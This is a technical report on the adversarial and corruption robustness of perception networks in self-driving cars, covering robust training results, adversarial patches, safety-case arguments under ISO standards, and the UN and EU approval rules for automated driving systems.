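On VOC, the robust backbone halves the loss of clean AP50 and raises the score under attack by 13 points. ConvNeXt-T, a newer network similar in size to ResNet-50, improves both scores further. The choice of head mattered much less than the backbone. With the same robust backbone, three very different detectors scored between 25.2 and 27.7 under attack on COCO.

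The low learning rate keeps detection training from erasing what the backbone has learned. At the full rate, clean AP50 on VOC fell from 69.7 to 54.2, and AP50 under attack fell from 32.2 to 21.2. The detection stage takes about as long as ordinary training because it uses "free" training. Ten-step PGD took about ten times as long and gave almost the same result. Training the backbone adversarially takes three to four times as long as ordinary pretraining, but developers can download backbones already trained this way.

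Accuracy fell most for small objects. With a robust ResNet-50 backbone, AP on clean COCO images fell by 36% to 38% for small objects in the three detectors, compared with 20% to 25% for large ones. Under attack, AP on small objects was only 5 to 6. In a road scene, small objects include the distant pedestrians and vehicles that a car needs to detect early. Li and colleagues also found that the attacks mainly made detectors miss objects or mistake background for objects, rather than confuse one kind of object with another.

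Their results also exposed a flaw in earlier tests. RobustDet, a 2022 defence, uses an extra network to recognise attacked images and process them differently. Its developers reported an AP50 of 41.5 under attack, but it scored 0.7 when the attack took smaller steps, because the extra network only recognised large changes. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still ranks RobustDet above adversarial training, apparently using the original scores. AutoAttack is slow on detectors and partly specific to classifiers, and detection research has no standard test as strong, so even the better scores may be too high.

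### Detectors that limit the rate of change

Lébé and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constant of most of the SSD detector instead of using adversarial training. Their LipSSD uses orthogonal layers, and a second version, SLipSSD, allows the output to change faster. The perturbation budgets are l2 distances.

| Data set and budget | Detector | Clean AP50 | Attack on labels | Attack that hides objects |
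|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 3.0 | Ordinary SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| VOC, 3.0 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 19.5 |
| VOC, 3.0 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | Ordinary SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 75.9 |

On KITTI, a data set of real driving scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, SLipSSD matched the ordinary detector on clean images and did far better under attack. This is the best evidence here that a driving detector can gain some robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the attack budget was tiny, since a change of length 1.0 spread evenly over a 1024×1024 colour image alters each value by about a seventh of a grey level. The budget on VOC was about ten times as large per value, and the detectors lost 14 to 22 points of clean AP50 on that data set.

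The two approaches also work together. On VOC with a budget of 5.0, an ordinary SSD with adversarial training scored 64.1 AP50 on clean images and 38.4 under a label attack not used in training. SLipSSD with the same training scored 61.2 and 53.7. None of these detectors has a certificate, because the box-position predictor has no Lipschitz limit, and box matching and non-maximum suppression are hard to include in a proof.

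### Segmentation and multiple sensors

Li and colleagues also applied their training method to panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects. It is scored by panoptic quality (PQ), which combines how many objects the network finds with how well their outlines fit. Under their attack at 4/255, an ordinary network's PQ fell to 1.5, while a network trained adversarially with a robust backbone scored 20.6. An earlier adversarially trained network scored 15.9 under a weaker attack. These scores were all measured under attack, so they don't show how much accuracy robust training loses on clean images. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), researchers have also used robust training for lane detection.

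Stereo cameras measure distance from the shift of an object between two images. If an object 50 metres away shifts by 10 pixels, a perturbation that makes the network measure 9 pixels increases the estimated distance to about 56 metres. At 10 metres the shift is 50 pixels, and the same one-pixel error changes the estimate by only 0.2 metres. Stereo distance estimates are therefore most sensitive to perturbations at long range, where the driving system needs them for early warning.

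Adding lidar can limit the damage from an attack on the camera, but only if the network doesn't rely too heavily on the damaged images. BEVFusion relied too heavily on them in the tests with darkened images.

### Printed patches and altered signs

An attacker on the street can put a printed pattern on a sign or a jacket, but can't adjust every pixel in a car's camera. The pattern changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it falls outside the small epsilon-balls used in robust training. Enlarging the ball does not help. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an l-infinity ball centered on an image of a white sign needs a radius of 1 to include the same sign with a black sticker, and a ball that size contains every possible image.

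Adversarial patches can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports digital tests on seven detectors. A patch designed for YOLOv9 cut that model's AP to 6.95%. Patches also worked on detectors they were not designed for, with every score below 45%. A printed patch has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change, so digital results may overstate the danger on the road.

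Developers can train on patches directly. *IPG* (2025) uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images to protect clean accuracy, but that accuracy still fell somewhat on COCO. The attacker can then design a new patch for the retrained detector. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeated this cycle of attack and retraining with YOLOv10. Patches from later rounds worked on a wider range of detectors, and adversarial training alone did not protect the detector well enough. Certified patch defences, such as the masking method for traffic signs, avoid this cycle, but only for patches up to a stated size.

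### What the trade means for safety

Robust training adds misses on ordinary frames and removes misses on attacked ones. If every error does the same harm, it reduces the total only when the share of attacked frames is larger than:

extra clean errors / (extra clean errors + errors avoided under attack)

For the ResNet-50 gesture network, the threshold is 25 / (25 + 75), so at least a quarter of all frames would have to be attacked. Replacing the best ordinary network with the adversarially trained ViT-Large lowers the threshold to about 5.5%. For SLipSSD on KITTI, the threshold is zero, but only against very small changes.

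Almost no vehicle will face attacks on 5% of its frames. But at 30 frames per second, one extra percentage point of error adds errors on 1,080 frames an hour for each camera, even if nobody attacks the vehicle. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about street signs, and expect designers to reject robust training if it makes a car worse at reading ordinary signs.

Frame counts don't measure how much harm each error does. A tracker can often compensate for a single missed frame, but an attacker can hide a pedestrian for several seconds at a dangerous moment, so a rare attack may do harm out of proportion to the number of frames it affects. However, the extra errors on ordinary frames can also persist, as they did when the lidar robot failed repeatedly while driving forward.

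Average accuracy can also hide large losses in particular classes. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes studies in which adversarial training reduced accuracy much more for some classes than for others. If a detector loses two points overall but most of the extra misses are distant pedestrians, the change is far more dangerous than one would expect from the average.

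## How a robustness result enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It usually starts with one broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on motorways". The developer breaks that claim into narrower ones until a test result, a proof or some other evidence can support each one. A certified accuracy or a score under attack can serve as evidence if the developer can show what it implies about a car on the road.

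### Software without a written specification

Engineers normally write down what safety-critical software must do, then review and test the code against that specification. Car makers do this under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They rate each safety-critical function from A to D according to how often a dangerous situation arises, how well a driver could control it and how severe the harm could be. A function rated D needs the most rigorous development and testing.

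A neural network fits this process badly. Its code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and processing a single image runs nearly all of them, so a test suite can cover the code completely and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves. That behaviour depends on millions of weights, which no reviewer can check one by one.

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, discussed the problem with Swedish vehicle makers and engineering firms in six workshops. The participants could not settle several basic questions about ISO 26262:

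- Is a network a single software unit or a larger component?
- What counts as sufficient test coverage of a network?
- Which measure of accuracy belongs in the requirements?
- Can engineers treat a misclassification like a hardware failure, for which the standard has target rates?

Comparing a network's errors with hardware failures is awkward because worn parts fail at random, whereas a network with fixed weights normally makes the same mistake every time it gets the same image.

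Borg's team also surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries in 2017. Robustness stood out as the most important challenge, and 29 respondents rated it "extremely important". They considered adversarial attacks slightly less urgent than the other challenges. Workshop participants often used "robustness" to mean little more than "something you can trust", and their examples were dusk, rain and sun glare. The industry therefore mainly wanted corruption robustness, which training on epsilon-balls does not reliably provide.

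Perception networks lack a specification because nobody can write one. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that engineers can describe an intersection by its lanes, signs and weather, but not by every pixel pattern these could produce. The training data and the loss stand in for the specification, but they leave much of the network's behavior unspecified, so two networks with the same score can have completely different weaknesses.

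Local robustness fills a small part of this gap, but it doesn't specify the correct label for an unlabelled image.

### What the newer standards add

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A perception network can miss a pedestrian when nothing has malfunctioned, simply because its training did not prepare it for the scene. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Abrecht and colleagues illustrate its chain of cause and effect with a stop sign:

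1. The network has a weakness: small changes to the scene can alter its output.
2. An adversarial patch in the scene triggers the weakness.
3. The network misses the stop sign.
4. The car fails to stop.

An error at the third step doesn't always lead to the fourth. For example, if the network mistakes an unfamiliar sign for another sign that also means "stop", the car still stops. ISO 21448 also requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and to keep monitoring vehicles after release.

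ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI in production vehicles. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. ISO explains that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. A developer who relies on robustness has to choose and justify a perturbation set and a pass mark. By June 2026, ISO had marked the document for revision.

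### A worked example with stop signs

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the document to a camera-based traffic-sign detector. He wrote the example for BSI, the British standards body. It starts from the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles of driving. Using the camera's frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance, the engineers turn this into three requirements:

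- The detector must find stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must correctly report none in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The exact wording of the first requirement matters. At 16 metres a second (about 58 km/h), a car covers the last 80 metres in five seconds, or 150 frames at 30 frames per second. A detector that misses a scattered 5% of the frames of every sign scores 95% and still gives the car plenty of chances to react. But a detector that misses one sign in twenty in all 150 frames, and never misses the others, also scores 95%. The safety case therefore has to limit consecutive misses as well as the average miss rate.

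The next step is to translate the three requirements into a measure that machine-learning engineers use. The detector must reach a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. It must also be robust, which here means keeping that score over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign, rather than within an epsilon-ball.

Each condition has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations. The data must include every combination that can occur. Hawkins's data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, so even if all the combinations could occur and the images were spread evenly, each combination would have only about 30 images, or less than one per kind of sign. The set also has too few images of heavy rain. The developers therefore add synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI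 for glare and rain.

The developers train many versions of a YOLO detector and choose one that meets both requirements and gives the best trade-off between missed and false detections. People who took no part in development then assemble separate test data, with extra images at the extremes of each range and in difficult combinations of conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

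The final check uses DeepCert, a method that increases the strength of a condition, such as haze, until the network no longer meets its requirement. The chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5. Hawkins describes DeepCert as a source of both test evidence and formal verification. But mAP is an average over test images, so this figure alone does not prove that the detector will find a given sign at every haze level up to 0.5.

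The developers still have to show that the "high" fog in the requirement is no denser than a haze of 0.5. If it is denser, Hawkins suggests revisiting the requirements, for example by restricting the vehicle to a certain level of fog. The check is also meant to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, which requires measuring how well people read signs in the same haze.

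### The chain from a hazard to a claim

The table sets out the argument for fog as a chain. Each row has to support the next.

| Link | Stop-sign example | What the developer has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car drives through a stop sign | The analysis has found the situations that matter |
| Requirement on the network | Find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres | Meeting it makes the hazard rare enough |
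| Perturbation set | Haze from 0 to 0.5 | It represents the fog on the vehicle's roads |
| Training method | Add synthetic fog to the training images | It has not weakened the network elsewhere |
| Result | mAP of at least 0.90 up to a haze of 0.5 | The test or proof is sound |
| Claim about operation | The car stops at stop signs in fog | The road matches the tests, and the rest of the vehicle copes with the remaining misses |

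The training method matters least to an assessor, who can judge the finished network by its results. Adversarial or certified training helps the safety case only if it improves those results, or makes them easier to prove, without making the network too much worse in other respects.

Suppose the developer uses certified training with an l-infinity ball of radius 2/255 as the perturbation set, and reports 60% certified accuracy. If the road images are like the test images, the network would have no guarantee on 40% of them, or 43,200 frames an hour at 30 frames per second.

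If the network's clean accuracy is 80%, it misreads 21,600 of those 43,200 frames even without any perturbation. It reads the other 21,600 correctly, but either some perturbation inside the ball causes an error or the verifier has failed to rule one out. The safety case can't rely on any of the 43,200 without a further argument.

### From local robustness to a failure rate

Whether 60% is good enough depends on which frames have a guarantee and how much the others matter. Abrecht and colleagues note that safety engineers treat risk as exposure multiplied by severity. An ordinary training loss or test average weights every image equally. It reflects exposure only if each kind of scene is as common in the data as on the road, and it doesn't account for severity.

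Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, build exposure into the safety case. Their main measure is the network's error rate in operation:

error rate = sum over inputs x of Op(x) × [1 if the network's label for x is wrong, 0 if it is right]

The operational profile, Op(x), gives the probability that the system receives input x. For a classifier that handles one image at a time, the error rate under this profile equals the probability of failure on demand, a measure engineers already use for systems such as emergency shutdowns.

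A robustness proof can then bound the error rate. If a verifier proves that the network gives the right label throughout some regions of the input space, errors can occur only outside those regions, so the error rate is at most u, the probability that the next input falls outside all of them. (The paper calls u a lower bound, but its formula gives an upper bound.) The table shows this calculation with invented figures.

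| Condition | Share of driving | Share of inputs in proven regions | Contribution to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 70% | 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% |
| Rain | 15% | 40% | 0.15 × 0.60 = 9% |
| Fog | 5% | 10% | 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 37.5% |

Clear weather contributes most because it is so common. If an error in fog did ten times as much harm as an error in other conditions, fog would account for more than half of the weighted total, and the developer should work on fog first.

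The bound u on the error rate assumes that the verifier is free of errors and that every image in a region truly has the label the proof gives it. Neither assumption is certain, because verifiers are sometimes wrong and an epsilon-ball can contain images that people would label differently. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the assessor state a confidence θ that the error rate is at most u.

Testing or operation can then raise that confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference does this without assuming anything about the error rate beyond the stated bound. It considers every distribution of error rates that fits the bound and uses the least favourable one. Suppose the required error rate is r, which is no smaller than u, and the network passes n independent tests without a failure. The confidence that the network meets the requirement is then at least:

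θ(1 − u)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − u)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ ]

If there is 90% confidence that the network's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and the requirement is at most 1 in 1,000, then passing 3,000 tests raises the confidence that the network meets the requirement to 99.3%.

The bound of 37.5% does not help this calculation, because it still allows a true error rate just above 1 in 1,000. In the least favourable case, the network therefore fails the requirement however many tests it passes. Robustness proofs can support this argument only when the share of inputs they leave uncovered is smaller than the required error rate. With a certified accuracy of 60%, that share is hundreds of times larger than the required rate.

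The prior confidence would have to come from other evidence about how the developer chose the data, designed the network and trained it. Zhao and colleagues suggest linking each of these activities to the part of the error it reduces, but they call quantifying most of those links an open challenge.

### Test images and future frames

Even with 60% certified accuracy, the proven regions around the test images contain almost none of the frames that a car will see, because a certificate for one photograph covers hardly any other photograph. Suppose a camera takes two pictures of a motionless scene, and sensor noise changes each pixel value with a standard deviation of one grey level. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, about 16% of the values (roughly 24,000) will then differ by more than two grey levels between the pictures. An l-infinity ball of radius 2/255 around the first picture excludes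 the second if even one value differs by more than two levels, so a certificate for the first picture does not cover the second.

The developer can partly close this gap by treating the test images as a sample and estimating the share of future frames that the verifier would certify. If it certifies 6,000 of 10,000 independent test images, the share for new images from the same source is very likely between 59% and 61%.

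This estimate requires independent images that match the conditions on the road. Ten thousand consecutive video frames cover less than six minutes of driving, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they are not independent. Road conditions also change over time. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooter riders, who are missing from many older data sets and whom a detector would probably label as pedestrians.

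The system can also check each frame as the car drives. If the network has a known Lipschitz constant, the system can calculate a certified radius for every frame with almost no extra computation. Borg and colleagues recommend a related design, the safety cage, in which a separate monitor checks the network's input and switches to a simple, conventional program when the input looks unfamiliar. The monitor can be much simpler than the network, so engineers can develop it to a stricter safety rating.

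A monitor that intervened whenever a frame lacked a certificate would be useless at 60% coverage, since it would intervene 12 times a second. It could instead wait for ten uncertified frames in a row. If frames were independent, about one in 10,000 runs of ten would be entirely uncertified. In practice, a worn sign in low sun may remain uncertified for the vehicle's whole approach. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, also treat several missed detections in a row as much more serious than a single miss.

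### Stable mistakes

A certificate computed on the road shows only that small changes to the input would not alter the network's answer. It can't show that the answer is correct, because the correct label is not available while driving. A network could therefore classify a dirty stop sign as a speed-limit sign with a large certified radius in all 150 frames of the approach.

Probabilistic robustness, the share of random changes to an image that leave the network's output unchanged, has the same limit. Zhao's definition compares the network's outputs with each other and never with the truth, so a network that outputs "no sign" for every image scores 100%.

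Certified accuracy on labelled test images avoids this problem, because it counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly. Images on the road have no labels, so the vehicle needs a separate source of information, such as another sensor or a map of stop signs. The network's own confidence is a poor substitute. Willers and colleagues cite work showing that ReLU networks can be extremely confident about inputs far from their training data.

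### Choosing a perturbation set that represents a hazard

Because fog and glare usually fall outside an epsilon-ball, a certificate for the ball may correspond to no hazard in the vehicle's safety analysis.

One reply is to measure the probability of failure instead of the worst case. The 10,000-pixel classifier from the first section has no certificate, but its probabilistic robustness is indistinguishable from 100%. Zhao therefore associates adversarial robustness with security, and probabilistic robustness with safety and reliability.

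Probabilistic robustness is easier to measure on large networks, because the tester only has to run the network on random samples. If 3,000 random perturbations of an image leave the network's answer unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such perturbations would change it. A stricter requirement needs many more samples or methods designed to find rare failures.

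Averaging the measure over all the inputs a vehicle meets, weighted by how often each occurs, gives a figure for the whole network. Some researchers estimate those frequencies by dividing the input space into cells and counting the operational data points in each.

Few training methods aim directly at probabilistic robustness. Adversarial training normally searches for the input with the highest loss, which may be an isolated point. Zhao proposes searching instead for the centre of the largest region in which every input causes an error, because removing that region should prevent more random failures. He presents this as an objective and leaves an efficient algorithm to future research.

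The result still depends on how the tester generates the perturbations. Neither independent noise on every pixel nor the epsilon-ball resembles fog. Parametric perturbation sets fit the hazard better, because the developer can compare each parameter's range with the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive. Hawkins's haze test does this, and several of the probabilistic methods that Zhao reviews can handle rotation and shifting. The developer then has to show that the formula generating the perturbations resembles the real condition, which for fog requires photographs taken in fog.

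### Certificates and attackers

The 2025 paper *Position* disputes that a certificate offers security, because an image that an attacker has already altered can have its own certificate. This objection applies even though the epsilon-ball was designed to represent an attacker. A certificate may also be weak evidence of robustness to weather.

The threat itself may also be unrealistic. Willers and colleagues argue that an attacker needs access to a car's image buffer to change individual pixel values, and they consider this threat probably negligible for vehicles because it is hard to carry out on many cars. An attacker with that access could replace the whole image, so they would have no reason to limit each pixel change to 2/255. A sticker on a sign can affect every passing vehicle without access to any of them, but the change it makes to the image lies far outside a small epsilon-ball.

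A developer can still use adversarial training against this threat. Willers and colleagues recommend first stating what the attacker can do, then choosing a defence to match. They note that PGD training can use stickers or rotations instead of small pixel changes. The safety case then depends on whether the stated attacker is realistic. Willers and colleagues leave the choice of attacker to each project because no standard defined a suitable one when they wrote.

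### From the network to the vehicle

Zhao describes safety as a property of the whole system. A car with an imperfect network can be safe if its other parts catch the errors, but a robust network can't make up for weak brakes. He considers it an open question how to turn evidence about a network into a reliability claim about the system.

Redundancy is the usual way to tolerate errors, but its benefit is easy to overestimate when the redundant channels fail in the same conditions. Suppose a camera network and a lidar network each miss 1 object in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same object 1 time in a million. But suppose all the misses happen in fog, which affects 1% of driving, and each network misses 10% of objects there. Each still misses 1 object in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same object 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times as often, even if their errors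 within the fog are independent. Zhao and colleagues identify this kind of dependence as one reason it is hard to derive a requirement for one channel from a requirement for the whole system.

Compositional verification offers a more formal connection. Engineers divide the system into parts, prove something about each, and combine the proofs. For example:

1. A proof about the steering controller shows that the car stays in its lane as long as the measured lane centre is within 20 centimetres of the true one.
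2. A proof about the network shows that its measurement stays within 15 centimetres for every image in the perturbation set.
3. Together they prove that the car stays in its lane whenever all its images belong to that set.

From the first proof, engineers can work out how accurate the network has to be instead of guessing the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues set their steering limit in a similar way, but one of their networks left its lane even though its average drift was below that limit. The average can stay low despite one large error on a bend, and each steering error changes the camera's next image.

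Frames without a certificate also break the combined proof, because its second step no longer holds for them. Engineers can replace that step with a measured error rate, but the conclusion then becomes a probability that depends on how errors cluster over time.

### Robustness and explanation

The safety-concern lists from the car supplier Bosch treat brittleness and incomprehensibility as separate problems, although developers have promoted robust training as a way to make black-box networks acceptable. In the 2020 list of nine concerns, Willers and colleagues include adversarial defences among the measures against brittleness. They list only methods that reveal something about how the network reached its answer as measures against incomprehensible behaviour, such as highlighting the decisive parts of an image or making the network output an object's attributes. Abrecht and colleagues keep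 the two concerns separate in their expanded list of fourteen.

Safety engineers look for the causes of errors as well as their frequency. Fault tree analysis, for example, works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Willers and colleagues explain that this is difficult with a neural network, because nobody can trace a reliable causal path from the input pixels to the network's output.

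Robust training may change which cues a network uses. The traffic-light classifier, for example, stopped using its 9,900 weak pixels, and an engineer can read that change directly from its weights. In a deep network, the engineer may know that no small change to a photograph will alter the output, but not whether the network recognised the sign, the pole or the shape of the junction.

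## What regulators ask of driving systems, and whether robust training supplies it

Some regulators approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale, while others let the manufacturer certify it and step in if it proves unsafe. In 2020, Ayers and colleagues argued that black-box networks posed a fundamental problem for regulatory acceptance, and presented robust training as a promising answer. Europe had no approval procedure for driverless vehicles until 2022, and a UN forum adopted global rules in June 2026, so the argument can now be compared with actual requirements.

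### The argument of 2020

The argument starts from the V model, a common way to develop safety-critical products. Each design stage produces a specification, and a matching test stage later checks the product against it, but a perception network has no such specification.

Verifying a trained network helps less than verifying ordinary software. When a verifier finds a failure in a conventional program, an engineer can correct the faulty code. With a network, the engineer typically adds training examples and retrains, and the next check may find a failure somewhere else. Ayers and colleagues compare this to whack-a-mole and prefer to build verification into the training.

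They also make the stronger claim that robust training is the most promising approach towards formally verified networks. But formal verification makes a network easier to approve only if the authorities want proofs about networks, which depends on the rules.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain.

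The forum adopted two parallel instruments because countries regulate vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty, in which one country's authority approves a vehicle type and the other countries applying the regulation accept that approval. UNECE (2026), the UN commission that hosts the forum, lists cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles among the categories the regulation covers. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty and also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

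The manufacturer's main duties are as follows:

- **Safety management system:** run audited procedures for managing safety over the driving system's whole life cycle.
- **Safety case:** document the argument and evidence that the system can safely perform the entire driving task.
- **Credible testing:** test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the test environments are credible.
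- **In-service monitoring:** collect and report data on how safely the vehicles perform after deployment.

A robustness result could support the safety case, as the previous section described. Tests with simulated fog or glare could also be part of the virtual testing if the simulation is credible enough.

The rules compare the driving system with a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an independent register of UN vehicle papers, a July proposal for the guidance calls this a general, technology-neutral comparison and would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply it. This standard arguably already implies some robustness to small perturbations, because a change of two grey levels never makes a person misread a stop sign. The argument is weak for changes that never occur on the road, but stronger for a sticker that causes the network, but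 not a human driver, to misread a sign.

Neither instrument sets a general pass mark for safety. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the instruments rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also finds no single bright-line performance metric.

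### Is there a duty on machine learning?

UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the published summary of the global regulation, lists the duties above but none specific to machine learning, perception networks or robustness. The legal text may still contain such a duty, since a summary can leave out detailed clauses. The drafters did discuss the subject. CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025), a paper from two industry associations, concerns clarifying a "statement on use of artificial intelligence" linked to the draft.

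Manufacturers and authorities will also have a shared guidance document, which the forum plans to adopt in March 2027. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) explains, with examples, safety cases, the credibility of simulations, and driving in nominal, critical and failure situations. It is a natural place to describe good evidence about a perception network. The May draft supports the rules but adds no new obligations, so a binding robustness requirement would need an amendment to the regulations.

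The assessment process that authorities follow is also unfinished. In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 has no specific assessment provisions for some of its requirements, and contains some assessment provisions that match no requirement. An authority that receives a certified accuracy as part of a safety case will therefore have to judge for itself how strong the figure is as evidence of safety.

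A separate UN working group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems. The June 2026 version, UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, identifies risks at each stage of the AI lifecycle and seven that affect the whole system, including insufficient documentation and traceability. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an August outline for revising it uses perception as one of its example applications and takes illustrative risk-management practices from ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The group plans to submit a formal version in June 2027.

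### When the UN rules take effect

The UN will treat Regulation 185 as adopted, and it will enter into force, around 30 January 2027 unless more than one fifth of the treaty's members object. The notice that the United Nations (2026) sent them on 30 July gives them six months to do so. UN News reported in June that the regulation would enter into force in roughly a month, which is wrong for Regulation 185. The mistake may come from confusing the date of the notice, about five weeks after the vote, with the date of entry into force.

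A member can also accept the regulation but apply it later, so it may not take effect everywhere on that day. In late 2026 the objection period was still open, and no manufacturer could yet obtain an approval under Regulation 185.

Countries that voted for Global Technical Regulation No. 26 have to put it through their own rule-making process, and the regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. The US Department of Transportation had already asked for public comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment*.

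### What EU approval asks about perception

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how a fully automated vehicle gets approval in the EU. It covers vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking.

This regulation addresses perception problems more directly than the summaries of the UN rules do. Its definition of operational safety covers hazards from false or missed detections, and from conditions such as fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. Its critical scenarios include heavy rain and low sun glaring into cameras. Evidence of corruption robustness is therefore clearly useful here. The definitions do not mention small worst-case changes to pixels.

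A manufacturer has to fill in an information document, and several of its entries could include robustness results:

- the driving system's basic performance, such as detecting objects and responding to them
- the main design provisions that keep the vehicle safe under faults and operational disturbances
- the scenarios and methods used to verify and validate the system

The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Overall risk includes ordinary errors as well as errors under attack. A manufacturer whose robust network misses more pedestrians in clear weather could not rely on the network's score under attack alone, and would have to show that the vehicle's overall risk was still no higher than that of a manually driven vehicle.

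Until March 2026, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 vehicles of a fully automated type in the EU each year. That month, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules, adding requirements for automated valet parking so that the EU can lift the limit for vehicles that park themselves.

The new tests let an authority check perception without examining the network. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The vehicle must stop before reaching it, then continue once they remove it. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for extra conditions.

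Such a test can fail to reveal errors that the vehicle has time to correct. At the maximum speed of 30 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 7 metres to stop. If an object comes into view 12 metres away, the network can miss it for about 5 metres, or 18 frames at 30 frames per second, and the car will still stop in time (ignoring any delay before it brakes). That is reasonable for the purposes of the test, since the missed frames did no harm, but the same misses could matter if a child stepped out 8 metres ahead.

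Eight successful stops are also weak evidence about rare failures. If the eight were a random sample of parking situations, passing all of them would show only that the vehicle fails in less than 31% of such situations, with 95% confidence. The authority therefore has to rely heavily on the manufacturer's documentation and monitoring after approval.

### Approval without opening the black box

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how the 2022 regulation handles systems that nobody can fully inspect. It starts from sociologist Jenna Burrell's three kinds of opacity: companies keep algorithms secret, most people lack the skills to read them, and machine learning works in ways that even experts find hard to follow. Eriksson adds a fourth kind, which arises because a vehicle's behaviour emerges from its interactions with an open physical environment.

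According to Eriksson, the regulation responds by confining driving to an operational design domain, testing the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of its components' mechanisms, and moving part of the testing to public roads and to surveillance after the vehicle is on the market. He concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty, and that regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after deployment, with the public as subjects of a continuing experiment.

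PaRoT takes the opposite approach by trying to settle a question about the network before deployment. Robust training can address at most part of the third kind of opacity. It doesn't explain the network's outputs, and it reveals little about how pedestrians and other drivers will react to the car.

Monitoring can also detect failures that are too rare to appear on any test track. Suppose 1,500 vehicles each drive 50,000 kilometres in a year, or 75 million kilometres in total. If a certain kind of failure never occurs over that distance, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that its rate is below about one per 25 million kilometres. This assumes that every such failure leaves a trace, but there may be none when the network misses a pedestrian and the car happens not to hit them. Eriksson's objection also remains, because the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates.

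### The AI Act and its exception for vehicles

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not prescribe a training method, so a developer could use robust training, a monitor that rejects suspicious inputs, or both.

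For type-approved vehicles, this duty applies only indirectly. Under Article 2, most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply to AI systems in products covered by the EU's vehicle type-approval laws. Article 109 requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules under Article 11 of Regulation 2019/2144. The Commission adopted the 2022 regulation on automated driving and the March 2026 amendment under that article.

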